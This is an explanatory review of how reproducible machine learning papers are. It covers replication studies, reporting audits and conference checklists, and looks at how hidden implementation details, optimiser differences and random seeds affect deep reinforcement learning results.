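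The same reasoning applies to the table's most surprising result, that the team reproduced all four papers that didn't specify a seed. This is very weak evidence about the effect of leaving out the seed, because the team classed a missing seed as a problem with the code, and replicators can see such a problem only if they have code to read. Six of the seven papers with code were reproduced, whatever else was wrong with them, so four picked at random from those seven would all be successes 43% of the time. The other code problems look harmless for much the same reason.

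The team also fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts whether a paper was reproduced by giving each type of problem a weight and combining the weights. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, with the largest weights on mismatched datasets, unspecified seeds and unexplained splits. But the team fitted 20 weights to 22 papers and tested the model on the same papers, so it was almost certain to score well, and the weights add little evidence beyond the counts.

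An ambiguous description of the implementation was the most common problem, but one of the least useful for telling failed replications from successful ones. It affected 12 papers, of which seven failed to replicate and five replicated. Outsiders evidently resolve many ambiguities by guessing or using a standard library. The team did not record exactly what was unclear in each paper, so the study does not show which ambiguities ruined a result and which hardly mattered. The team suspects that researchers may not know which information is important to include. If so, an author choosing what to redact could also misjudge this and remove something that outsiders can easily replace.

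### Missing hyperparameters again

Gundersen and colleagues reproduced four of the six papers that left out hyperparameters or other experiment settings. Raff had reproduced only 38% of such papers, well below his overall rate. Gundersen's team calls its result surprising, because conferences routinely ask for these settings in their checklists.

The two results don't really conflict. Four successes out of six are compatible with any underlying rate from about 30% to 90%, which includes Raff's 38%. That alone could explain the difference, but there are other possible reasons:

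- **A lower bar.** Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as partly reproduced if a single experiment led to the original conclusion. A badly chosen learning rate may lower a method's score without changing which method wins. Raff's 75% threshold was stricter.
- **Settings in the code.** Where the authors had shared their program, it probably contained values that the article omitted, a source that Raff did not use.
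- **The order of problems.** A replicator may notice that a setting is missing only when the rest of the program is nearly ready. A team that is still looking for the right dataset might never get that far, in which case missing settings would be recorded mostly for papers that were going well.

The study is too small to show which of these mattered. Like Raff's, though, it found that outsiders can often reproduce a paper that leaves out its hyperparameters.

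### What volunteers ran into

Conferences have organised replication on a larger scale. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* describes a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students doing a course project, tried to reproduce papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019. They could use any released code and contact the authors. Volunteers signed up for 173 papers, but reviewers assessed only 84 reports. Some of the missing reports may be failures that nobody wrote up. The organisers did not publish an overall success rate because they found that most reports did not suit such a coarse summary.

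"Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research" lists seven reasons why results in machine learning are hard to reproduce. Four concern missing or faulty materials: different training data, an underspecified model or training procedure, unavailable or incorrect code, and underspecified metrics. The other three are improper statistics, selective reporting and exaggerated conclusions, which extra detail would not fix. The list has no counts, so readers can't tell from it which reason is the most common.

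*Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* categorizes what volunteers wrote under "What was easy" and "What was difficult" in 70 reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions of the challenge. Available code was among the main things that made the work easier. The main difficulties were missing algorithm steps or architecture details, and missing "nuance details". The paper lists missing hyperparameters and the need for a lot of computing power separately, among the limitations that volunteers mentioned.

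This ordering resembles that of the causes Raff recalled, but these gaps only delayed the volunteers. All 70 reports describe successful reproductions, so without failures for comparison, they cannot show which gaps stop people altogether.

The 2022 edition offers a rough check on the figure of six out of seven. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduces a test of how well AI agents can rerun published research, counts 28 reports on papers whose code and data were both fully available. Of the 28 volunteers or teams, 18 (64%) reproduced their paper fully and ten only partly. That rate is close to the five full successes out of seven (71%) in Gundersen and colleagues' study. However, volunteers choose their own papers, and those who fail to reproduce anything may not submit a report.

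Papers can be hard to reproduce even when their code is shared. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints that users had posted on GitHub, a site where researchers publish code, and found 7,553 reports of reproduction problems concerning 1,149 papers from three conferences. In each group of papers examined, 52% to 59% of the complaints described what the study calls a "silent wrong setup". This means that the released configuration, data, trained model or evaluation procedure does not match what the paper describes, even if every script runs without an error.

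Li and colleagues included only papers with at least one complaint, so their figures show where people get stuck with released code, but not how often it fails. When a program crashes, the user knows something is wrong, whereas a program with the wrong setup can produce a believable but incorrect score.

### How often papers leave these details out

The audit of 400 papers by Gundersen and Kjensmo gives a baseline for 2013 to 2016. *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* (2018) summarises its result: no paper documented everything needed for a full reproduction, and papers adequately reported only 20–30% of the factors that the audit covered. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, later revised some of the audit's criteria and recounted. Among its 325 empirical papers, they found:

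| Detail | Papers that gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment setup, including hyperparameters | 223 | 69% |
| Pseudocode | 177 | 54% |
| Open dataset | 171 | 53% |
| Data split | 126 | 39% |
| Hardware | 89 | 27% |
| Software with version numbers | 46 | 14% |
| Code for the method | 29 | 9% |

Authors in that period were thus much more likely to describe their settings than their data splits. If the pattern in Gundersen and colleagues' small study is real, omitting the data splits also harms replication more than omitting the settings.

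Coakley and colleagues then extended the count to 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the text of each paper for the same seven details. About 92% of the papers were empirical. The share of these with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share of papers that gave at least five of the seven details rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% gave all seven in 2024.

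Reporting of other details improved more slowly. The share of papers describing their data splits rose by about 2.2 percentage points a year up to 2018, but by only 0.4 points a year from 2019. The share describing their experiment setup rose by about 1.2 points a year throughout. Both trends are somewhat uncertain, because the language model was less accurate on these details than on most. When the researchers checked 160 papers by hand, roughly a quarter of those the model had rated as adequately describing the setup did not. Many of the model's errors on splits were wrongly negative, because it rated papers as inadequate for not describing a tuning set they had never used.

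The figures for code have a different weakness, because the language model looked for a link or a clear statement that the code was available but did not follow the link. Hicsonmez and colleagues followed the links in papers from 2021 to 2025 and used another language model to inspect the downloads. Coakley and colleagues report open code for 69% of empirical papers in 2024. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three conferences that both studies cover, Hicsonmez and colleagues found training or test code for only about 49% of accepted papers that year. Some links were dead, and some repositories held little more than a short README file.

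Hicsonmez and colleagues also describe a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all the conferences they studied, but their own counts only partly support this. At the same three conferences, the share of papers with training or test code barely changed, from 49.1% to 48.6%, while the share with training code fell from about 45% to 40%. Outsiders need training code to repeat the whole experiment. Test code only lets them check the authors' trained model, and only if it has been released.

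Commercial secrecy does not seem to make papers less detailed overall. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with at least one industry author to purely academic ones and found no consistent difference across the seven details. In 2024, academic papers provided code more often at all five conferences, while papers with an industry author described their data splits more often. So companies may be withholding code while describing their experiments fairly well.

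Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that a company gains much from withholding its code. They argue that if the paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the method, withholding the code delays them only a little, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. But some papers fall between these two cases. Outsiders partly reproduced four of the 15 papers without code in Gundersen and colleagues' study. Even a short delay may also be useful to a company trying to stay ahead of a competitor.

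### Did checklists make papers more complete?

Conferences responded to the reproducibility problem with checklists, in which authors state whether their paper includes items such as data splits, hyperparameters and code. NeurIPS introduced one for all submissions in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has asked for an optional statement since 2022.

Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of the seven details was becoming more common before and after each conference introduced a checklist. The rate increased in 15 of the 35 combinations of detail and conference, slightly fewer than the half expected by chance (p = 0.84). Only hardware descriptions improved faster at all five conferences. The researchers concluded that papers were already becoming more complete and found no evidence that checklists accelerated this.

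But the test could easily have missed an effect. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, which is very little for estimating a trend. Details that most papers already include also have less room to improve. And the test compared rates of improvement, so it would not detect a one-time jump when a checklist was introduced. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* reports that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019, when the conference introduced both its checklist and a policy of expecting code. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, five of the seven details improved faster after the checklist was introduced, including data splits and experiment setup.

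A ticked checklist box is also weak evidence that a paper includes the detail. Authors said that they had supplied code with about 40% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those. Authors also said that they had clearly described their mathematical setting, algorithm or model in 97% of submissions, yet replicators often complain of missing steps.

### An estimate that rests on 22 papers

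Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of empirical AI papers that outsiders could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not test any papers to get these figures. They took the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' study and weighted them by how many papers shared what:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

In 2024, 64% of papers had both open code and open data, and 27% had only open data. At replication rates of 86% and 33%, about 64% of all papers would replicate (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%).

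The estimate is therefore uncertain, because it relies on two rates from small samples, six out of seven and five out of 15. The figure for 2024 would be about 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their Wilson intervals and about 78% if both were at the top. The upward trend is more certain than the level, because the estimate must rise with code sharing as long as papers with code are easier to reproduce. This also means that the trend is not separate evidence that replication has become more successful.

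The calculation also assumes that rates from highly cited papers of 2012 to 2016, with a limit of 40 hours, apply to every paper at five conferences up to 2024. It applies the 86% rate to any paper that mentions available code, although that figure comes from papers whose code Gundersen and colleagues had found and used. Coakley and colleagues describe the reproducibility of papers with private data as unknown, but the formula gives these papers a success rate of zero. Leaving them out would change the estimates to about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a noticeably smaller rise.

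## Why do deep reinforcement learning results depend so much on details that papers omit?

Replication attempts seldom show which of a paper's omissions caused the difficulty. In reinforcement learning, however, researchers have run large experiments that vary one or a few details and keep the rest fixed. Some have also recorded what delayed them when they reimplemented a method. These experiments and accounts show how much a detail can matter and how hard it is to find without the original code.

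### Learning from data that the agent makes itself

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward after each action. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. Training is meant to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over one game or one attempt at a task.

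Policy-gradient methods do this by trial and error. The agent acts for a while with its current policy π, whose weights are θ. For each action a in a situation s, the program estimates the advantage A(s, a), meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average action there. It then moves the weights in the direction

average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

This makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely. A second network, the value network, usually estimates this average by predicting the return from each situation. The agent then collects new data with the changed policy, and the cycle repeats.

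The estimates are only reliable close to the policy that produced the data, so a large step is risky. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) uses a simpler device. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

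min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

With ε = 0.2, a good action stops adding to this sum once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Small choices can compound because the policy produces its own training data. If one poor update makes a simulated robot fall over early, the next batch of data consists mostly of falls, and the agent has little good behaviour to learn from. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, gets the same photographs however badly it is doing. The value network in reinforcement learning also has to predict returns that shift whenever the policy does. A wrong setting can therefore stop learning altogether, usually without an error message.

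### The same algorithm with other settings and other programs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) measured how much such choices change the scores of four methods on simulated robots. The researchers changed one setting at a time and averaged five runs with different random seeds. They also tested the effect of the seeds themselves, which the next section covers.

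Their most dramatic result came from changing the size of the policy network. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that should run forward, PPO reached a return of 2,201 with two layers of 64 units. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a setting used in other published work, it got −1,180, which is worse than standing still. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same change reduced the return from 2,790 to 61. Enlarging the value network in the same way only lowered the HalfCheetah return to 1,523, and a larger policy network made little difference to the original TRPO program (1,939 against 1,791). The size of the policy network is therefore a critical detail for PPO but a minor one for TRPO, a closely related algorithm.

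A replicator could probably improve on −1,180, however. Henderson and colleagues kept every other setting at its default and found that the larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence. They suggest that a different learning rate or clipping range might compensate. Someone who saw the collapse and measured the updates would have a good idea of what to try.

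The scale of the rewards is a less obvious setting. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 does not change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers that the value network has to predict, and therefore the size of the corrections during training. DDPG, another popular method, failed to learn HalfCheetah when Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. Factors of 1 or 10 often worked well, but the effects differed between robots and depended on whether the network had a normalisation layer. The papers they reviewed used factors of 0.1 or 1, and TRPO batches of 5,000 to 25,000 steps. A reader told only that "we used standard settings" would therefore have several candidates to try, but not very many.

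They also ran three TRPO programs with nominally the same settings:

| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab library | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines library | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The Baselines program was the worst of the three on HalfCheetah but the best by a small margin on Hopper, so none of them is simply broken. But their settings differed more than the table shows. The rllab version offered only a linear value function, while the others used a neural network, and the programs trained their value functions with different optimisers. In a separate comparison over 500 training rounds, rllab averaged 3,576 on HalfCheetah and Baselines averaged 1,046. The gaps between programs are real, but unexplained differences in code don't account for all of them.

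### Nine details in the PPO program

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the lines responsible. They went through the standard PPO program, which is part of OpenAI Baselines, and listed nine code-level details that the PPO paper leaves out or barely mentions:

1. It limits how far the value network's predictions can move in one round.
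2. It rescales the rewards.
3. It draws the starting weights by a special method (orthogonal initialisation), with a different scale for each layer.
4. It lowers the learning rate during training, for some tasks.
5. It cuts off extreme rewards.
6. It normalises observations to mean zero and variance one.
7. It cuts off extreme observations.
8. It uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers.
9. It caps the overall size of each correction to the weights.

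Two of these show how little a reader could infer from the paper. According to the paper, the value network learns by minimising the squared error (V − V_target)². The program instead minimises

max[(V − V_target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_target)²]

Suppose the old prediction was 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 10.2, the second term stays at (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24. That is larger than the first term, so moving closer to 12 doesn't reduce the loss again until the next round.

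For reward scaling, the program keeps a running total R, updated at every step as R ← γR + r, where r is the latest reward and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. It then divides r by the standard deviation of all the values R has taken so far. If the agent earns 1 per step and the standard deviation of R is 25, the learning algorithm receives 0.04. The program does not subtract a mean. Doing so could turn a small reward into a penalty. Someone told only that "rewards were normalised" would more likely divide by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, and would get different numbers.

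These two details also interact, because a limit of 0.2 on the value network is very tight if returns run into the thousands but fairly loose if the program has scaled them down to about one.

### How much the details were worth

Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute for a full ablation of the first four details, which means testing every combination of them switched on and off. They trained all 16 combinations on two robots with five seeds each, choosing the best learning rate for every combination. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate each made a clear difference, and reaching the highest scores required all three. Clipping the value network's loss showed no clear benefit.

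They then separated PPO's core idea from its details. They stripped the details from PPO, added them to TRPO, and trained at least 80 agents for each score:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

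Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. The share depends on whether one first adds the details to TRPO or first switches to PPO's update. On Hopper, PPO beat plain TRPO by 470 points, of which the details account for 423 if they are added first and 371 if the update is. On Walker2d, the details explain the entire gain in one order but only 52% in the other. On Humanoid, they explain 60% in one order, and in the other TRPO with the details overtakes PPO. Their conclusion is therefore fair, though the majority is sometimes narrow. The comparison also slightly favours TRPO with the details, because the team searched for the best set of details for it and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO used the standard set.

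They also removed the clipping of ρ, the idea that the PPO paper presents, and kept whichever details worked best. On all three robots, this version scored higher than PPO with clipping but without the details. This may be partly because clipping controls the policy less tightly than its description suggests. At the start of each round the old and new policies are identical, so every ρ equals 1 and the clip has no effect on the first step. That step can move ρ well beyond the intended range, and in the experiments the largest values of ρ were regularly that far out.

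The second row of the table is perhaps the most useful for replication. PPO without any of the listed details still reached 83% to 85% of the full score on each robot, once the team had tuned its learning rate and a few other settings. An outsider using this version would have failed to confirm the published number but would still have had a robot that walks, provided that the rest of the program was correct. Even Engstrom and colleagues had a bug in their first versions of PPO and TRPO, which they thank a colleague for finding.

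### Which of fifty choices matter

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When all the choices were picked at random, the agents learned almost nothing. With so many choices, at least one is likely to be bad enough to prevent learning. If each of 50 choices independently had a 5% chance of preventing learning, only about 8% of the programs would work.

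So they started from a configuration that already worked, and varied one group of related choices at a time, such as everything to do with the network's structure. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 20 random settings for the rest of the group. Some of the results:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Much smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer | 66% better on Humanoid |
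| Normalising observations | Crucial on every robot except Hopper |
| Normalising the value network's targets | Crucial on two robots, harmful on one |
| Learning rate | Very strong, but a common default worked everywhere |
| Lowering the learning rate over time | Small gains, except for 15% on Ant |
| Clipping the value network's loss | Harmful |
| Clipping observations after normalising them | Little or none |
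| A constant called epsilon in the optimiser | None found |

The scale of the policy's initial weights surprised Andrychowicz and colleagues most, because papers rarely mention it. With small weights in the last layer, the agent's first actions are moderate and hardly depend on what it observes, which apparently helps it learn faster. Many details that look technical enough to be important made no difference.

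Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with an activation function called ReLU, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found it the worst of those they tried and preferred the hyperbolic tangent. Each study held different things fixed, so both could be right about their own program. This makes it hard to rank details by importance in a way that holds for every program, and it would also be hard for an author who wanted to withhold the most critical detail from a paper to identify it.

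### A catalogue of 37

These ablations covered only simulated robots. In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Huang and colleagues set out to match the official program on other tasks as well. Thirteen of the details apply everywhere, nine to Atari games, nine to robots and similar tasks, five to networks with memory and one to a special kind of action. Some have no known justification. One Atari detail makes the agent press "fire" at the start of certain games. The team found no paper that mentions it, and nobody from DeepMind or OpenAI in an online discussion knew where it came from.

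The official PPO program changed over time. The PPO paper reports a score of about 275 on the game Breakout. A revised version of the program scored 114 in a 2018 benchmark, and the last version, from January 2020, scored about 409 when Huang's team ran it. Researchers therefore could not tell from the public code what a correct replication should score. Results are fairly similar across libraries that copied the last version and vary more across other libraries.

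One of the 37 details, the value of a small constant called epsilon, can be found only in the code. Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into changes to the weights, adds epsilon to a divisor that may be close to zero. The PPO program sets it to 10⁻⁵, while the PyTorch library's default is 10⁻⁸. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, the paper does not mention this value, and the program does not even list it among its adjustable settings. But Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the constant made no difference on their robots, so a detail can be nearly impossible to guess without affecting the results.

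### What held people up

The experiments above measure effects on scores. People who rebuilt a method have also described how long it took and how they found the problem. Their accounts date from 2017 to 2023, and better libraries have since removed some of the obstacles.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes rebuilding a 2017 method from OpenAI and DeepMind, in which an agent learns from human judgements of short video clips. A network called the reward predictor turns those judgements into rewards. Rahtz planned to spend about three months on this side project but needed eight, plus about $850 of rented computing. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation.

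About two months of that went into one fault. The program feeds observations into both the policy and the reward predictor, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them for the predictor. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, which hid the mistake. Rahtz got a clue when training improved a lot after the agent was shown the difference between successive frames. Taking the difference removes the constant background, which suggested that the scale of the raw images was the problem. Later, Rahtz reran a configuration that had seemed to work, and it succeeded in only one run out of three.

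Rahtz left out the normalisation by mistake, and a more complete paper might not have prevented that. But until Rahtz found the mistake, the problem could just as well have been a detail missing from the paper.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes rebuilding DQN, DeepMind's 2015 method for playing Atari games. The researchers could consult the original code, so theirs was not an independent reproduction in the sense used here, but it shows which details they needed the code for. The most valuable was a training rule that treats losing a life as the end of the game. The DQN paper mentions this rule in a single sentence that is easy to miss. On Seaquest, agents trained with the rule did much better throughout. On Breakout, agents without it caught up about halfway through training, but their scores were less stable.

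Other details appeared only in the code or contradicted the paper. In the pseudocode, the network appears to learn after every step, but the program updates it after every fourth. The paper cites a standard optimiser, RMSProp, but the program uses a variant that also subtracts the square of the average gradient. Roderick and colleagues kept the standard optimiser because the variant was awkward to add to their software. To compensate, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of the original value. Their agent scored 19.7 on Pong against 18.9 in the original, 339 against 401 on Breakout, and 6,309 against 5,286 on Seaquest.

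### A difference between two libraries

The last account concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write text that people prefer, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra rebuild OpenAI's 2019 version of RLHF. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow library, and the team used PyTorch, which most researchers had moved to.

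Both libraries offer Adam, and both let the user set epsilon. But they apply it at different points in the calculation. If m is the running average of the gradient, v the running average of its square, and t the number of updates so far, the steps are proportional to

- **TensorFlow:** m / (√v + ε)
- **PyTorch:** m / (√v + ε · √(1 − β₂ᵗ))

With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the extra factor is about 0.03 at the first update and slowly approaches 1. The same epsilon therefore gives PyTorch a much smaller denominator early in training, so it takes larger steps wherever v is small. After two rounds of training, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about six times as large in PyTorch as in TensorFlow, and PPO's clip applied 4.4 times as often. A version of Adam that copied TensorFlow's formula brought the numbers close to the original.

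The team could see this because they had run OpenAI's program, saved its prompts, responses and rewards, and fed the same data to their own program. Even a perfect list of hyperparameters would not have revealed the problem, because epsilon was the same in both programs. The problem had little effect on performance with the small GPT-2 model, but it made the early updates visibly more aggressive with the larger GPT-2 XL.

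The rebuild matched OpenAI's learning curves on two tasks that train a model to write in a certain style. According to the version on ICLR Blogposts, OpenAI's original datasets were partly corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar ones. In an informal test, they also found that leaving out one division by the sampling temperature made the policy drift too fast and perform worse. They did not attempt a full reproduction of the summarisation tasks, where a run took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000, at about $31 an hour for the machine. In the run they did try, the reward rose but the model did not show the copying behaviour that OpenAI reported.

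### The same pattern in language models that reason

By 2025 researchers were using reinforcement learning mainly to teach language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. Many use GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (whose rebuilding a later section describes). GRPO drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage from its reward r:

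A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that papers contradict each other about nearly every part of this recipe. For example, one recommends normalising over the whole batch instead of the group, and another recommends leaving out the standard deviation. To compare such choices, Liu, Liu and colleagues implemented them in one open-source program and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems.

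Dividing by the standard deviation is an example of a choice that can help in one setting and hurt in another. Suppose a model gives eight answers, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, every answer gets an advantage of +1 or −1. If seven are correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the wrong answer gets −2.65. The division therefore gives more weight to the few wrong answers on easy problems, where nearly all answers are right. Liu and colleagues found that training on easy data was more stable without the division.

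"Tricks or Traps? A Deep Dive into RL for LLM Reasoning" reports that the effect of most techniques depends strongly on the model, the data and the rewards. For example, giving equal weight to every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of every answer helped models that had only been pretrained, but did little for models that had been trained further. Combining this weighting with rewards normalized by the group mean and batch standard deviation beat both GRPO and its more elaborate successor, DAPO. An outsider may therefore not need a laboratory's full list of tricks, and may do better with a shorter one. However, the experiments cover only mathematics and one family of fairly small models, so the ranking could change elsewhere.

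Some details still decide whether training works at all. *ConfClip* (2025) adjusts the reward according to the model's confidence in its answer, then clips the result. Without the clipping, the model gave only wrong answers after a few steps. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the researchers trained one model only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. By default, the popular training library verl subtracts the average reward from each reward. Because the rewards were identical, this would have made every advantage zero. The researchers switched this step off and mention it in an appendix. A reader who missed that line and kept the default would see no learning, although an advantage of exactly zero is easy to notice.

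### What a search can find

Discount factors, network sizes and reward scales, like learning rates, have familiar ranges, so a skilled reader can recover many of them by trial. Andrychowicz and colleagues' results suggest that about 20 attempts can make considerable progress within one group of settings. But they started from a program that already worked, and they had almost no success when they chose all the settings at random. A complete working configuration, even for a related task, therefore helps a replicator more than any single missing value, and public libraries now supply one for the well-known algorithms.

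Unmentioned steps are harder to recover because nobody tunes a setting, such as the scale of the last layer's starting weights, without knowing that it might matter. For PPO, the published catalogues have largely solved this problem by listing the hidden steps, but a truly new method would have no such list. Similar lists are emerging for language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of weighting tokens, shaping rewards and clipping, which are much the same choices that Liu and colleagues tested.

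The remaining details are mostly visible only in code, such as a library's formula for Adam, an update rule that contradicts the pseudocode, or the version of the program that produced the published score. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) showed that timing can also make results irreproducible, even with the hyperparameters under control, in a common design where some processes collect data while another trains the network. These details matter most to someone who needs to match the original curve. Roderick and colleagues got comparable scores with a different optimiser, and PPO lost only about a sixth of its score without its nine details.

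A replicator can also use the original code to find where their own program goes wrong, which no list of details can replace. The ICLR Blog Track post recommends giving both programs the same seed and comparing their numbers step by step until they diverge. Without the code, Rahtz had to wait for a lucky clue. Published scores help a little, because an outsider can use them to judge when to stop looking for errors. The same post treats a score of 400 on Breakout as a quick test of whether a PPO program is faithful. An author who redacts the method but reports its results in full still makes this kind of check possible.

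## Does an unreported random seed prevent replication?

Chance affects how well an agent learns, so a rebuilt program can score badly even if it contains every detail of the original. If the authors leave out the random seed, nobody can repeat their run exactly. Separately, when scores vary widely between seeds, a replicator with a low score can't tell a faulty program from an unlucky run. Publishing the seed helps only with exact repetition, and often not even with that. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced all four papers in their study that had unstated seeds, which is weak evidence that the seed matters only for exact repetition.

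### Repeating a run exactly

A seed is enough if everything else about the run stays the same. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of DQN in which they controlled every source of randomness. They trained it five times on the Atari game Breakout and got five identical learning curves. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each:

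| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Which stored experiences the network learned from | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Random repetition of actions by the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the order of the rows is uncertain. But the perfectly repeatable score of 146.7 was well above the average of 108.6 for runs with other starting weights. Someone who knew only the repeatable score would probably have expected too much from the method.

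The rounding row shows why a seed may not be enough. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they compound as a reinforcement learning agent trains, so runs with the same seed diverge.

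PyTorch has a setting that makes these calculations repeatable on a given machine. Nagarajan and colleagues still got different curves when they ran their deterministic program on two machines. They list possible reasons for such differences: libraries change their routines between versions, compilers produce different code for different graphics processors, and ordinary processors differ in their operations and precision.

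Language models that run on shared servers can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests a server processes together changes with demand, which can change the order of the arithmetic. Engineers can prevent this, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% when they do. Researchers who use commercial models may have no seed to report. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) says that the public interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not let users set one.

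The seed is close to useless for an independent reproduction. A new program will usually request random numbers in a different order, so the same seed produces different starting weights and a different order of data. The seed mainly helps people who already have the code, for example to check that the reported run happened or to find out why a result doesn't replicate elsewhere.

### When identical programs look different

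Henderson and colleagues showed that results from a few runs can be misleading. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and the difference was significant in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

These figures are averages over the whole course of training, not the result of a single test of ten final scores. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the researchers don't explain how they chose their split. The experiment shows that such a split can occur, but not how often.

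Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a better idea of how often such false differences appear. They too compared a program with itself, using DDPG on HalfCheetah with five runs per group, and got a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, wrongly found a difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, did so about 10% of the time.

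So false alarms are not that common with a suitable test, but authors often didn't use one. Pineau reported at NeurIPS in 2018 that only 5% of 50 reinforcement learning papers from that year used significance tests.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A small number of runs can also hide a real difference. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of s between runs, and the true averages of two methods differ by d. If a researcher runs each method n times, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). The researcher wants d to be large enough, relative to this noise, to be detected reliably. The required number of runs per method is

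n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Here z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and z_b sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 0.84, so n is about 15.7 × s²/d². Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63.

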